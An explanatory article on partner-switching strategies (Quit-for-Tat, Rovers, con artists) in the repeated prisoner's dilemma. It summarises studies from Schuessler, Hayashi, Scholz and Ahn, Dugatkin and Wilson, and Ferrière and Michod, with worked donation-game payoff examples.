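# Quit-for-Tat and Roving: partner-switching strategies in the evolution of cooperation

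## What changes when players can leave a prisoner's dilemma?

Quit-for-Tat and Roving are opposed strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can change partners. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of cooperation between self-interested players. A Quit-for-Tat player cooperates with every partner and stays until that partner defects. A Rover defects on a partner and then leaves for a new one. Much of the classic theory of how cooperation evolves assumes that players cannot leave, but the coauthors, firms and government agencies that Scholz and Ahn (2011) use as starting examples in *QUIT-for-TAT and the Endogenous Structure of Cooperation in Voluntary Dilemmas* usually can.

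Scholz and Ahn use the name Quit-for-Tat, but most of the literature calls the same basic rule Out-for-Tat, the name in Hayashi's *From TIT-for-TAT to OUT-for-TAT* (1993).

### The game and its payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, two cooperators get R each, two defectors get P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S, where T > R > P > S.

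Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. But if both players defect, each gets P instead of the R they would have got by cooperating. Models of the repeated game usually add the condition that R is at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

The donation game is the simplest case, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls it the benchmark for testing how cooperation evolves. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs in one round are these:

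| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| **Player defects** | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

In the donation game, defecting always earns a player exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whether the partner cooperates (3 against 2) or defects (0 against −1). Each act of cooperation adds b − c = 2 points to the pair's total, so the rate of cooperation can be calculated from the average payoff. A population whose members average 1 point a round, for example, is cooperating half the time. If c rose to equal b, mutual cooperation would score no higher than mutual defection, and no strategy could make cooperating worthwhile.

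### Why a fixed partner helps

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a single round or in a series with a known end. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start. Theorists therefore leave the end open. After each round, the pair continues with a fixed chance δ, called the continuation probability, and outside causes separate the players with chance 1 − δ. A pair that never separates by choice lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so δ = 5/6 gives six rounds.

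Tit-for-Tat is the best-known strategy for this game. A player using it cooperates first, then copies the partner's last move, and never leaves. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament of the repeated game, and Tit-for-Tat scored highest. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Its later record is more mixed. It came fourteenth of fifty in a rerun some twenty years later that closely copied Axelrod's set-up, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

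The logic that made it famous does not depend on tournaments. Suppose everyone plays Tit-for-Tat and one player considers becoming a staying defector, who defects in every round and never leaves. Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout, and each expects to earn

(b − c)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

The staying defector earns b in the first round. From then on the partner defects too, and every later round pays 0. Tit-for-Tat does at least as well when

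(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which rearranges to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold for δ is one third. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) states the same condition as an expected number of rounds above b/(b − c), which is 1.5 here. At δ = 5/6, a Tit-for-Tat player expects 12 points from a partnership with another Tit-for-Tat player, while a defector who stays with a Tit-for-Tat player expects 3.

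A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating faces the same threshold. The player saves c now but loses b in the next round, when the partner copies the defection. That round occurs with probability δ, so defecting once is worthwhile only if c exceeds δb. In both cases, the partner deters defection by inflicting a loss later, which works only if the defector is still there to suffer it.

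### Selection by payoff and evolutionary stability

In evolutionary models, players inherit or copy strategies rather than calculate what to do, and strategies that earn more leave more copies. Under the most common rule, a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the population's average payoff, with payoffs scaled so that none is negative. A strategy's share therefore grows when it earns more than average. The rule can represent births and deaths in biology, or people switching to strategies they see working in social science.

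A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. The usual test, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, is that a rare newcomer must earn less against the common strategy than the common strategy earns against itself. If those two payoffs are equal, the common strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind.

At δ = 5/6, neither staying defectors nor Tit-for-Tat players can invade a population of the other when they are rare. Among staying defectors everyone earns 0, while a lone Tit-for-Tat player loses 1 point in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. Among Tit-for-Tat players, a lone staying defector earns 3 while the others earn 12. Which strategy takes over therefore depends on the starting mix. Tit-for-Tat wins if it starts with more than a tenth of the population, the share at which both strategies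 earn 0.3 on average.

Tit-for-Tat is weaker against other newcomers. An unconditional cooperator in a Tit-for-Tat population earns the same as everyone else, because nobody defects and so nobody retaliates. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by luck, which lets defectors move in. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) call this an indirect invasion in *Repeated games with partner choice*. Many theorists therefore use the weaker standard of neutral stability, under which a rare newcomer may do as well as the common strategy but no better. Researchers once published conflicting proofs about whether Tit-for-Tat was evolutionarily stable because they defined stability differently.

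### Three freedoms that go by one name

Everything so far assumes forced play, in which partners cannot choose whether to continue. In selective play they can, and whether quitting is worthwhile depends on what comes next. In the lecture notes *Quitting Strategies*, Geritz (2016) lists the possibilities: a new game with another player, some other kind of game, or nothing at all. Models of exit use similar terms but differ importantly in what happens after a player quits.

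In the optional prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate, defect or sit out for a fixed payoff between P and R, such as 1 point in the donation game above. Defecting is then no longer always the best reply, because sitting out is better against a defector. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's example is a baboon that grooms itself when it could trade grooming with a partner. Players can sit out without memory or reputation by refusing everybody, but to refuse only known cheats they have to remember who cheated. In populations without memory, players who sit out, called loners, give way to cooperators, cooperators to defectors, and defectors to loners again.

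In *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, Khodarinova and Webb study a repeated game in which a player can end the association and live alone for a fixed payoff. Cooperation benefits if that payoff is neither too high nor too low. Geritz works out the extreme case in which a player has one partnership in a lifetime and gets nothing after quitting. Quit-for-Tat then resists defectors when R/(1 − δ) exceeds T, which in the donation game means δ above c/b, the same threshold as for Tit-for-Tat. The thresholds match because mutual defection in the donation game gives a payoff of 0 a round, so a defector gets the same payoff whether the partner leaves or defects forever.

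None of these models has room for a Rover, because a player who quits finds no new victim.

In some models, a player who leaves meets a stranger. All players without a partner enter a matching pool, are paired at random and begin again. *Leave and let leave* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, 2014) studies a minimal version in which each player always cooperates or always defects, and decides whether to stay based only on the partner's last move. Three letters describe each strategy. The first is C or D, for cooperating or defecting. The second is S or L, for staying or leaving after the partner cooperates, and the third is the same choice after the partner defects. Quit-for-Tat is CSL, a Rover is DLL and a staying defector is DSS. Tit-for-Tat is not among the eight possible strategies because it requires a player to change its act in response to the partner.

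Graser and colleagues allow much richer strategies, which can respond to everything that has happened within the partnership, but players still don't know how a new partner has treated others. They exclude this information on purpose because reputation could sustain cooperation by itself, and nobody could then tell what leaving had contributed.

The strategy DSL falls between Rover and the staying defector. It always defects, stays with any partner who tolerates this, and leaves other defectors. Zhang and colleagues call these players Out-for-Tat defectors because, in their usage, "Out-for-Tat" describes only the rule for leaving, regardless of whether the player cooperates or defects.

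Other researchers let players choose among individuals they know. In Hayashi's "prisoner's dilemma network", a pair forms only when both members select each other. Scholz and Ahn ran an experiment on the same principle, with 14 people in a group and 20 periods. Each person proposed partnerships to any number of the others, played with everyone who proposed back, and ended a partnership by not proposing again. To choose partners this way, players must recognise one another and remember who did what. In some sessions participants relied only on their own experience, and in others they could also share reputations by passing on recommendations. Memory alone limits a Rover. If nobody takes back a partner who has cheated them, a Rover in a group of 14 can exploit each of the other 13 only once, whereas in a large pool of strangers it can keep finding new partners.

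A result from one of these settings may not hold in another. Zhang and colleagues divide the earlier literature in much the same way. They warn that features that come with the exit option, such as endlessly repeated games, optional participation or a network of neighbours, may raise cooperation by themselves.

### Escape for the victim, escape for the cheat

When leaving leads to a stranger, it works in two opposite directions, both of which Graser and colleagues describe.

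The option to leave lets victims escape defectors. Under forced play at δ = 5/6, a Tit-for-Tat player paired with a defector who stays loses 1 point in the first round and then expects five more rounds of mutual defection at 0 points each. A Quit-for-Tat player loses the same point in the first round but then returns to the pool, where the next partner may be a cooperator worth 12 points. Leaving also punishes a defector who wanted to stay, if good replacements are hard to find.

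Leaving also lets defectors escape punishment. Tit-for-Tat retaliates in the second round, and by then a Rover has gone. In a population where everyone cooperates from the first round, a Rover who finds a new partner immediately earns 3 points every round while the residents earn 2. Raising δ does not help, because the Rover leaves whether or not the partnership would have continued. The condition δ ≥ c/b, which protects Tit-for-Tat under forced play, is therefore not enough here, and Graser and colleagues conclude that Tit-for-Tat stops being an equilibrium once players can leave. The same argument applies to any population that cooperates in the first round, including one made up wholly of Quit-for-Tat players. There, a defector who stays does as well as a Rover, because each victim leaves after one round and the defector returns to the pool to find another.

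Geritz reaches the opposite conclusion, that pairing players afresh makes no difference to which strategies are stable. The results differ because Geritz's equations for population growth follow only the players who are currently without a partner, and so in effect compare payoffs per partnership, which are 12 points for a cooperator and 3 for a defector. But a cooperator takes six rounds on average to collect those 12 points, and a defector who meets a fresh cooperator each round collects 18 in the same time. If all players age at the same rate, payoff per round determines who leaves more copies, so Graser and colleagues are right that the defector spreads.

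## How does Quit-for-Tat work, and where did it come from?

A Quit-for-Tat player cooperates in every round, whether with a stranger or an old partner. The player then stays if the partner cooperated in that round and leaves if the partner defected.

The player needs to know only what its partner just did, and uses no information from earlier partnerships. Izquierdo and colleagues consider this an advantage because most other explanations of cooperation rely on mental abilities that are fairly advanced for many animals.

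### What one defection costs

Quit-for-Tat is closely related to two strategies in the game with fixed partners, Tit-for-Tat and grim trigger (also called permanent retaliation). A player using grim trigger cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for as long as the pair lasts.

To compare the three, take a pair that would last six rounds in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Full cooperation would give each player 12 points. Suppose one player, the cheat, defects in round 1, returns to cooperating in round 2, and gives up after round 3 if the other is still defecting.

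| Rule of the cheated player | Response to the defection | Cheated player's total | Cheat's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | Defects in round 2, then cooperates | 10 | 10 |
| Grim trigger | Defects in every later round | 5 | 1 |
| Quit-for-Tat, if both find cooperators at once | Leaves after round 1 | 9 | 13 |

A Tit-for-Tat player gains by punishing a cheat. The cheat is cooperating again in round 2, so defecting earns the punisher 3 points rather than 2, while the cheat gets −1 instead of 2. Both finish 2 points short of what full cooperation would have given them, and cooperation then resumes. But if the cheat also plays Tit-for-Tat and defected by mistake, each copies the other's last move, so the two take turns defecting and average 1 point a round instead of 2. Axelrod (2000) notes in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that a single such mistake can echo indefinitely.

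Grim trigger is the strongest deterrent of the three under forced play, and where it cannot sustain cooperation, no other conditional strategy can. But if deterrence fails, each player earns 2 points less in every later round of mutual defection than they would have earned by cooperating. The game theorist James Friedman entered grim trigger in both of Axelrod's tournaments. It came 7th of 14 submitted programs in the first and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it did worst of the 39 programs that never defected first. According to Axelrod, rival programs would occasionally defect to test whether they could do so unpunished, meet an unbroken run of defections, and eventually give up. Announcing the threat might have deterred them, but a program had no way to do so.

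How much a cheat loses when its partner uses Quit-for-Tat depends on who else is available. In the table, both players find a cooperator immediately, and the cheat finishes with more than the 12 points it would have earned by cooperating.

A shortage of cooperative replacements would hurt both the cheat and the player who leaves. If every later partner had defected, the cheated player would have lost a point in each round and finished on −6, whereas staying with one defector and defecting back would have led to a total of −1. At δ = 5/6, a new partnership is worth 12 points with a cooperator and −1 with a defector. If q is the share of cooperators in the matching pool, the average value of a new partnership is 13q − 1. Leaving a defector who would have stayed is therefore worthwhile as long as more than one in thirteen players in the pool cooperates.

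Leaving also punishes a defector without requiring the punisher to defect. In *My Way or the Highway* (2006), Joyce, Thompson and colleagues describe Tit-for-Tat as conditional altruism among associates the players did not choose. They contrast it with kin selection and group selection, which both work by conditional association, or who ends up with whom. Their own strategy, MOTH, makes association conditional but altruism unconditional. Izquierdo and colleagues class it with Quit-for-Tat.

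### Exit in an anonymous society

The idea that the freedom to leave might resolve the dilemma predates the strategy's names. As *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* recounts, the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1985 that people can leave an exploitative relationship and look for a better one. That gives everybody reason to avoid defecting and to advertise that they cooperate.

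Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, modeled a large, anonymous market society as a contest of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either player could leave after each game. The strategies had no memory, there were no reputations, and nobody could identify or trace a defector, but cooperation between egoists could still emerge. Schuessler called the cooperative strategy CONCO, which Izquierdo and colleagues treat as essentially the same rule as Out-for-Tat.

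His result is surprising because the conditions are nearly ideal for Rovers. It arises because leaving partners sorts the population, even though pairing is random. Suppose half of a large population are Quit-for-Tat players and half are Rovers, everyone starts in the matching pool, and pairs break up only when a player decides to leave. In round 1 a partner is as likely to be a cooperator as a Rover, so Rovers average 1.5 points and cooperators 0.5. A quarter of the population is now in cooperating pairs and stays in them. Everyone else returns to the pool, where cooperators now make up only a third. Their share falls to a quarter after the second round and a fifth after the third.

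The Rovers' average score falls from 1.5 points in the first round to 1, 0.75 and 0.6 in the next three. The cooperators' average rises from 0.5 to 1, 1.25 and 1.4, because more of them have paired up and stayed together. After four rounds, the cooperators have averaged 4.15 points in total and the Rovers 3.85.

Quit-for-Tat produces assortment without players having to recognise cooperators in advance. This protects cooperators only when the pool of available partners contains enough defectors to make finding a cooperator there unlikely. A lone Rover can still invade a population of Quit-for-Tat players because it never meets another defector.

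*Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation* (EdK-Group, 2000) repeated Schuessler's test with a larger set of fifteen strategies. Some stayed with defectors and tried to reform them, and others tried to exploit the way the pool changes as cooperators settle. The opportunists often did fairly well, but in most settings the best performer was the strategy that always cooperated and left at the first defection.

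Axelrod, commenting on these simulations, doubted that such results generalize. The EdK-Group periodically made the lowest-scoring tenth of players switch to a randomly chosen strategy. A strategy that always scores slightly below average is safe under that rule, but it would die out if strategies multiplied in proportion to their payoffs. Axelrod also objected that a strategy's success depends on which others the researchers include, and he recommended letting new strategies arise by mutation. Izquierdo and colleagues later used payoff-proportional copying and mutation among all eight of their simple strategies. With an average lifetime of 50 rounds, the two most common strategies in the long run were Quit-for-Tat and the defector who stays with anyone willing to be exploited.

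### Ostracism and the moral programme

Scholz and Ahn also credit Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) with showing that Out-for-Tat can support cooperation, both between two players and in larger groups. This credit is loose, because Hirshleifer and Rasmusen studied a group that expels defectors and called their strategy Banishment.

Each round of their game has two phases. First, members may vote to expel, or "blackball", any other member, and a single vote is enough. An expelled player sits out that round and suffers a loss. The remaining members then play a prisoner's dilemma together. A player following Banishment cooperates until the last round and blackballs anyone who has defected, voted to expel without cause, or failed to vote against someone who deserved it. After one round outside, the expelled player returns and the others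 cooperate with them as before.

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, players can cooperate until the last round, even though knowing when a game will end normally destroys cooperation. Everyone still defects in the last round. The model assumes that a member's payoff when everyone defects does not depend on the size of the group, so expelling somebody just before that round does not lower the others' payoffs. This makes the threat of expulsion believable, which keeps players cooperating in the round before. The same threat works in every earlier round, provided that players lose more by being expelled than by cooperating and care enough about the future.

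No player in this game leaves or looks for a new partner. The game most resembles Quit-for-Tat with two players, when one vote suspends the pair for a round, but the same two players meet again afterwards. Group expulsion can also enforce bad customs as well as good ones. In a two-round example with six players, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that fear of expulsion can hold everyone to a custom that gives them 125 points each when they could have had 200.

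The rule appears clearly in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992), where Vanberg and Congleton ask whether it can be rational to be moral. They define morality as a general disposition, or programme, and judge its rationality by how well it does against other programmes. Their moral programme never defects and leaves a partner who does. In their simulation it succeeded against a variety of rivals, including Tit-for-Tat.

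Their argument depends on the exit option. Without it, a player who refuses ever to defect can't stop a partner from exploiting them, whereas Tit-for-Tat can defect in return. A player who can leave can stop the losses without breaking the moral rule against defecting. Their simulation shows that such a rule can do well against the programmes they chose, but Axelrod's warning about hand-picked rivals applies here too.

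### Contests in which players choose each other

In Hayashi's prisoner's dilemma network, two players interact only if they choose each other, so a strategy must specify whom to approach as well as how to act. Hayashi held a contest of computer programs in this setting because she doubted that Tit-for-Tat, which had proved successful between isolated pairs, would still be effective.

Out-for-Tat did well in Hayashi's contest. When choosing a partner, it gives first priority to the one from the last trial, unless that partner defected. Hayashi argued that, like Tit-for-Tat, it is nice (it never defects first), simple, responsive and forgiving. She described it as Tit-for-Tat applied to choosing partners.

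A Japanese simulation of the same year, *ネットワーク型囚人のジレンマ* ("Prisoner's Dilemma Network"), was designed to separate the effects of choosing partners and choosing moves. It had 28 simulated players and combined four ways of selecting partners with seven ways of playing, five of them variants of Tit-for-Tat. How a player selected partners affected its total score more than how it played. The best way of playing also depended on the way of selecting partners, and the whole relationship varied with the payoffs. Hayashi and Tosio Yamagishi continued this work with further Axelrod-style tournaments in *Selective Play* (1998).

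Hayashi calls Quit-for-Tat "forgiving" and Scholz and Ahn call it unforgiving because they describe different rules. In Hayashi's version, a defector loses first priority, but the rule doesn't forbid choosing that player again later. In Scholz and Ahn's version, a player never again proposes a partnership to anyone who has defected on them. Scholz and Ahn therefore compare their rule with grim trigger, though a Quit-for-Tat player refuses to play with the defector instead of defecting forever. The difference between the two versions disappears in Schuessler's anonymous society, where players could not recognise past defectors and so could neither forgive nor refuse them.

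In a small group where players sometimes defect by mistake, a Quit-for-Tat player may eventually run out of partners, because each mistake removes one possible partner for good. Scholz and Ahn consider a forgiving version that leaves only after a second defection.

### Why cooperators and defectors separate

The main prediction of Scholz and Ahn's 2011 model comes from letting a player keep several partners at once. In each period, a player gets 75 points from a partnership in which both cooperate and 25 from one in which both defect. A defector gets 100 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. Partnerships also become harder to maintain as their number grows, so a player with n partners loses 4.4(n − 1)² points a period. A player whose partnerships are all mutual cooperation does best with ten partners, for a net 393.6 points a period, while one whose partnerships are all mutual defection does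 best with four, for a net 60.4.

In a population of only Quit-for-Tat players and staying defectors, no partnership between the two types can last, because Quit-for-Tat players drop every defector they meet. Scholz and Ahn use pairwise stability, a standard idea from network theory, to find where this process ends. A network is pairwise stable when no player would gain by dropping a partner and no two players would both gain by becoming partners. In every stable network of their model, cooperators are linked only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors. Scholz and Ahn call the defectors' side "Nash-ville", after the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection. A statistically significant split of this kind also appeared in ten of their twelve laboratory sessions.

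This favours cooperators even when there are very few of them. Two Quit-for-Tat players who have only each other to cooperate with earn 75 points each, more than the 60.4 that a defector who stays with its partner can get from other defectors.

Scholz and Ahn use the model to dispute a well-known view in sociology. James Coleman and others hold that dense networks, in which a person's partners also deal with one another, help people to cooperate. In the Quit-for-Tat model, this density is a by-product of choosing partners. If each cooperator wants ten partners and there are eleven or fewer cooperators, they will all end up linked to one another. In a very large population, each could find ten cooperative partners who had never met, and would cooperate just as much. Scholz and Ahn therefore call clustering "an artifact rather than a necessary support for cooperation".

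Their claim is about density. Cooperators still have to meet each other more often than they would by chance, and they do so by leaving defectors. The claim is also partly true by construction, since Quit-for-Tat players cooperate with every new partner regardless of the network around them. Real people may behave better inside a close-knit group, and Scholz and Ahn accept that cooperative clusters could eventually win over some defectors. Dense groups can also form, even in a large population, when cooperators recommend their partners to one another, which reduces their losses to defectors while searching.

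Searching becomes riskier as the sorting goes on, especially if there are Rovers. Cooperators and staying defectors stop looking once they have enough partners, but Rovers keep proposing to new people, so they make up a growing share of those still available. Each extra partner also costs more than the last. An eighth partner adds 57.2 points a period to a player's costs, so the player gains a net 17.8 points a period if that partner cooperates and loses 57.2 if the partner defects. Making up for one period with a defector takes more than three periods with a cooperator. Scholz and Ahn therefore expect successful cooperators to search hard in the first few periods and then stop, possibly well short of ten partners, which leaves the Rovers with mostly other defectors to approach.

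## How does Roving exploit cooperators?

In a group of 14 people who remember one another, a Rover soon runs out of victims. In *ROVER* (1991), which gave the strategy its name, the biologists Lee Alan Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson modeled defectors who can always find more victims by traveling between separate groups of cooperators.

### Patches and travel time

Dugatkin and Wilson's environment consists of infinitely many patches of the same constant size. The residents play Tit-for-Tat and never move. A defector can move between residents within a patch or travel to another patch, but earns nothing while travelling between patches. Ferrière and Michod (1996), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations*, explain that this set-up allows the usual assumption of random encounters. Each patch is small enough for its members to meet many times, and the patches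 a defector visits are a random sample of the whole population.

Tit-for-Tat punishes a defector only from their second meeting, so the defector collects b from each resident it has not yet met and nothing from the others. A defector that stays in one patch therefore runs out of residents to exploit, but it can move to a new patch where it has not met anyone.

The best time to leave depends on how long the journey takes. Suppose a patch has ten Tit-for-Tat residents, and a visiting defector meets one of them at random each round. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the defector earns 3 points in the first round. In the second round there is a one in ten chance that the partner is the same resident, so the expected payoff is 2.7. It falls to 2.43 in the third round and 2.19 in the fourth. Meanwhile, the residents earn 2 points a round with one another. The defector's average per round,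 counting the rounds lost in travel, is as follows:

| Rounds spent in each patch | Instant travel | Travel takes 1 round | Travel takes 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 2.58 | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 2.34 | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.71 |

If travel is instant, the defector should leave after one round. If it takes one round, the best stay is four rounds, and the defector still earns slightly more than the residents. If it takes two rounds, the best stay is six rounds, but the defector earns less than the residents and cannot spread. The defector does better in larger patches because it takes longer to become known there. With fifty residents in each patch, it would earn more than them even if every journey took four rounds.

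Dugatkin and Wilson similarly concluded that unless travel between patches takes too long, defectors do better by moving on in search of naive cooperators, and there is an optimal time to stay in each patch.

### Leaving at once or leaving when found out

A Rover always leaves after defecting, whereas the defector that Izquierdo and colleagues label DSL stays for as long as the victim keeps cooperating.

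Which defector does better depends on how the victims respond and how quickly a defector finds a new partner. The table below gives average points per round in a large population made up almost entirely of the type of cooperator shown. Outside causes end a partnership with probability 1/6 after each round, and a player without a partner either finds one at once or loses one round searching.

| Cooperators' strategy | Search | Cooperator | Rover | Defector who stays while the victim cooperates |
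|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Tit-for-Tat | One round | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Always cooperate, never leave | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always cooperate, never leave | One round | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

A defector who stays with a Tit-for-Tat player after the first round usually meets defection in the second and earns 0. The Rover avoids this by leaving after one round. Against victims who tolerate exploitation, a defector does better by staying whenever finding a new partner takes time. A one-round search is enough to make roving unprofitable in both populations, but it does not protect cooperators who never respond to defection.

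Dugatkin's next paper, *The Evolution of the 'Con Artist'* (1992), was about defectors who move between groups. According to The Independent's *Ivory Towers*, a newspaper account of the paper, con artists "leave only once their cover is blown". They exploit the patch as a whole. They do well on arrival, but their rewards fall as their behaviour becomes known, until they would do better elsewhere.

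A con artist sometimes does better by settling in one patch, for example when it would lose more points by travelling than it would gain from new victims. In the ten-resident patch above, a newly arrived defector with 20 rounds left to live and a 15-round journey to the next patch expects about 26 points if it stays and at most 14 if it moves. Settling is therefore its best choice, but a resident would earn 40 points in the same time, so settling does not help defection spread.

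Dugatkin found that if con artists can invade, they usually become the majority, but his models settle at a mixture of con artists and Tit-for-Tat players. One reason is that as con artists spread, they meet each other more often and earn nothing from those meetings, while Tit-for-Tat players who already know each other still earn 2 points whenever they meet. The Independent summed up the result as most of us ending up cheating, which leaves out the condition that con artists can invade only when the payoff they lose to travel is small enough.

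Dugatkin also modeled cooperators who learn about con artists from each other as well as from their own experience. Sharing information shortened the longest journey that con artists could tolerate, or reduced their share of the population. Their share depended on how the information spread.

### How long a search and how long a partnership?

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar studied the same problem in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Mobile Organisms* (1993), using a model without patches of known residents. Their cooperators start by cooperating and leave if the partner defects, much as in Quit-for-Tat. The defector, whom they call a free rider, must then look for another cooperator to exploit.

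Roving's success depends on the search time, which is how long a defector takes on average to find a cooperator, and the coalition time, which is how long a partnership between two cooperators lasts. Enquist and Leimar concluded that cooperation does better when both are longer. A longer search leaves the defector with fewer victims over its lifetime, and longer coalitions let cooperators spend less time looking for partners.

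The donation game shows how the two quantities combine. Let cooperators stay together for L rounds on average, and let anyone without a partner search for s rounds. A cooperator earns b − c in each of L rounds and then searches for s rounds, while a defector earns b in one round and then searches for s rounds. The cooperator earns more per round when

(b − c)L/(L + s) > b/(1 + s), which rearranges to s > cL/[(b − c)L − b].

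With b = 3 and c = 1, the search must be longer than these values:

| Average partnership between cooperators | Search time needed |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 3 rounds | 1 round |
| 6 rounds | 0.67 rounds |
| 12 rounds | 0.57 rounds |
| Unlimited | 0.5 rounds |

If partnerships last 1.5 rounds or less, no search time is long enough to protect cooperators. The same limit, b/(b − c), applies to Tit-for-Tat when partners are fixed. Cooperation therefore still requires lasting partnerships when players can leave, but they are no longer enough. Even if cooperators never had to part, defectors would win if they could find a new victim in less than half a round.

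A defector's search time depends on how many cooperators are without a partner. If cooperators' partnerships often end for outside reasons, a defector finds victims sooner. Short partnerships can therefore hurt cooperators both by giving them less time together and by giving defectors more targets.

The biologist Alasdair Houston summed up the general lesson in the title of his 1993 comment, *Mobility Limits Cooperation*. Ferrière and Michod cite Houston for the broader criticism that models of the repeated game usually treat the chance of meeting the same partner again as a constant set by the modeler, although it depends on how long the players live and how far they move. If movement makes repeat meetings rare, the main condition of the argument for Tit-for-Tat no longer holds.

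### When cooperators move too

Ferrière and Michod accepted Houston's complaint but disputed the conclusion that mobility always harms cooperation. In their 1996 model, which extends one they published in 1995, Tit-for-Tat players and defectors both wander at random along a line divided into cells of two players each. At regular intervals, the two players in each cell play one round, and then all players may move or die before the next. Each type has its own mobility rate, which determines how far its members tend to wander.

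The chance that two players meet again, which Ferrière and Michod call w, now follows from mobility, the death rate and the time between rounds. A Tit-for-Tat player who meets a defector recognises it with probability w and defects, for a payoff of 0. With probability 1 − w the defector is a stranger, and the Tit-for-Tat player loses c while the defector gains b. In the donation game the average payoffs per meeting are therefore:

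| | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-Tat player** | b − c | −(1 − w)c |
| **Defector** | (1 − w)b | 0 |

If the two types were spread evenly along the line, a population of Tit-for-Tat players could resist rare defectors when w is greater than c/b, and a population of defectors could always resist rare Tit-for-Tat players. The same is true under forced play, with δ in place of w.

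Starting the Tit-for-Tat players in one small cluster changes the question to whether the cluster grows or shrinks at its edge. Ferrière and Michod use a mathematical result on travelling waves, due to Hutson and Vickers, to show that it grows when

(wb − c)/[(1 − w)c] > (m/M)^0.61,

where m is the mobility rate of Tit-for-Tat players and M that of defectors. The top of the left side is how much better a Tit-for-Tat player does than a defector when the partner plays Tit-for-Tat. The bottom is how much worse it does when the partner is a defector. With b = 3, c = 1 and equal mobility, the cluster expands if w is above one half. Evenly spread Tit-for-Tat players could not invade at all, so where the newcomers start makes a large difference.

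More mobility for Tit-for-Tat players raises the right side, making the condition harder to meet, and more mobility for either type can lower w. Even so, Ferrière and Michod found that Tit-for-Tat could invade only if defectors moved more than a minimum amount and the invaders moved about as much as the defectors or somewhat more. In a numerical example with no deaths and a cost of 0.21 times the benefit, a wide range of mobility rates was suitable. A lower death rate or a shorter interval between rounds widened the range.

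A simpler model that tracks only movement offers an explanation. The best place for a Tit-for-Tat player who leaves the cluster is next to another member who has left. Few players who hardly move ever get beyond the cluster's edge. In a cluster of 20 cells, the chance of leaving and ending up with a fellow member peaked at about 20%, when each player had a 92% chance of moving between rounds.

Mobility can also help Tit-for-Tat players retaliate. A victim and a defector who both move may land in the same cell again, and they are most likely to move far together when both are highly mobile. If the defector has moved towards the middle of the cluster, meeting its old victim prevents it from exploiting someone new in that round. If both have moved out among the defectors, the Tit-for-Tat player is safer with a defector it recognises than with a stranger.

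The minimum mobility is the least certain part of the result. Two neighbours who neither move nor die are certain to meet again, so w is 1 for them, and as w approaches 1 the condition holds whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A cluster whose members never moved could not spread, but by this reasoning very slight movement should be enough for it to do so. Ferrière and Michod acknowledge that their approximation of w requires mobility not to be too close to zero, which is the range where the minimum matters.

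Their model also assumes that the total number of players at each point on the line stays nearly constant. Hutson and Vickers (1995) dropped this assumption in computer simulations. They confirmed that Tit-for-Tat could invade, but also found that it could coexist with defectors indefinitely, which the 1996 model rules out.

### Where a departing defector lands

According to Ferrière and Michod, the earlier models by Dugatkin and Wilson and by Enquist and Leimar let only defectors move, represented movement by the time it takes, and studied whether defectors could invade established cooperators. Ferrière and Michod's own model lets both types move, tracks their positions, and begins with a single cluster of cooperators surrounded by defectors.

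The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whom a defector meets after moving. In the earlier models, a departing defector goes to a new victim, wherever that victim is. Burgess, Lorenzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Examining the role of individual movement in promoting coexistence* that the patches in these models had no spatial arrangement, so a defector was no more likely to land near its last victim than anywhere else. In Ferrière and Michod's model, a defector moves a limited distance and may meet the same Tit-for-Tat player again, or another defector.

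If defectors always reached a stranger, w in their formula would be 0. The left side of the condition would then equal −1 whatever the cost and benefit, so a Tit-for-Tat cluster could never expand. Defectors would also take over an established population of Tit-for-Tat players, since w would be below c/b.

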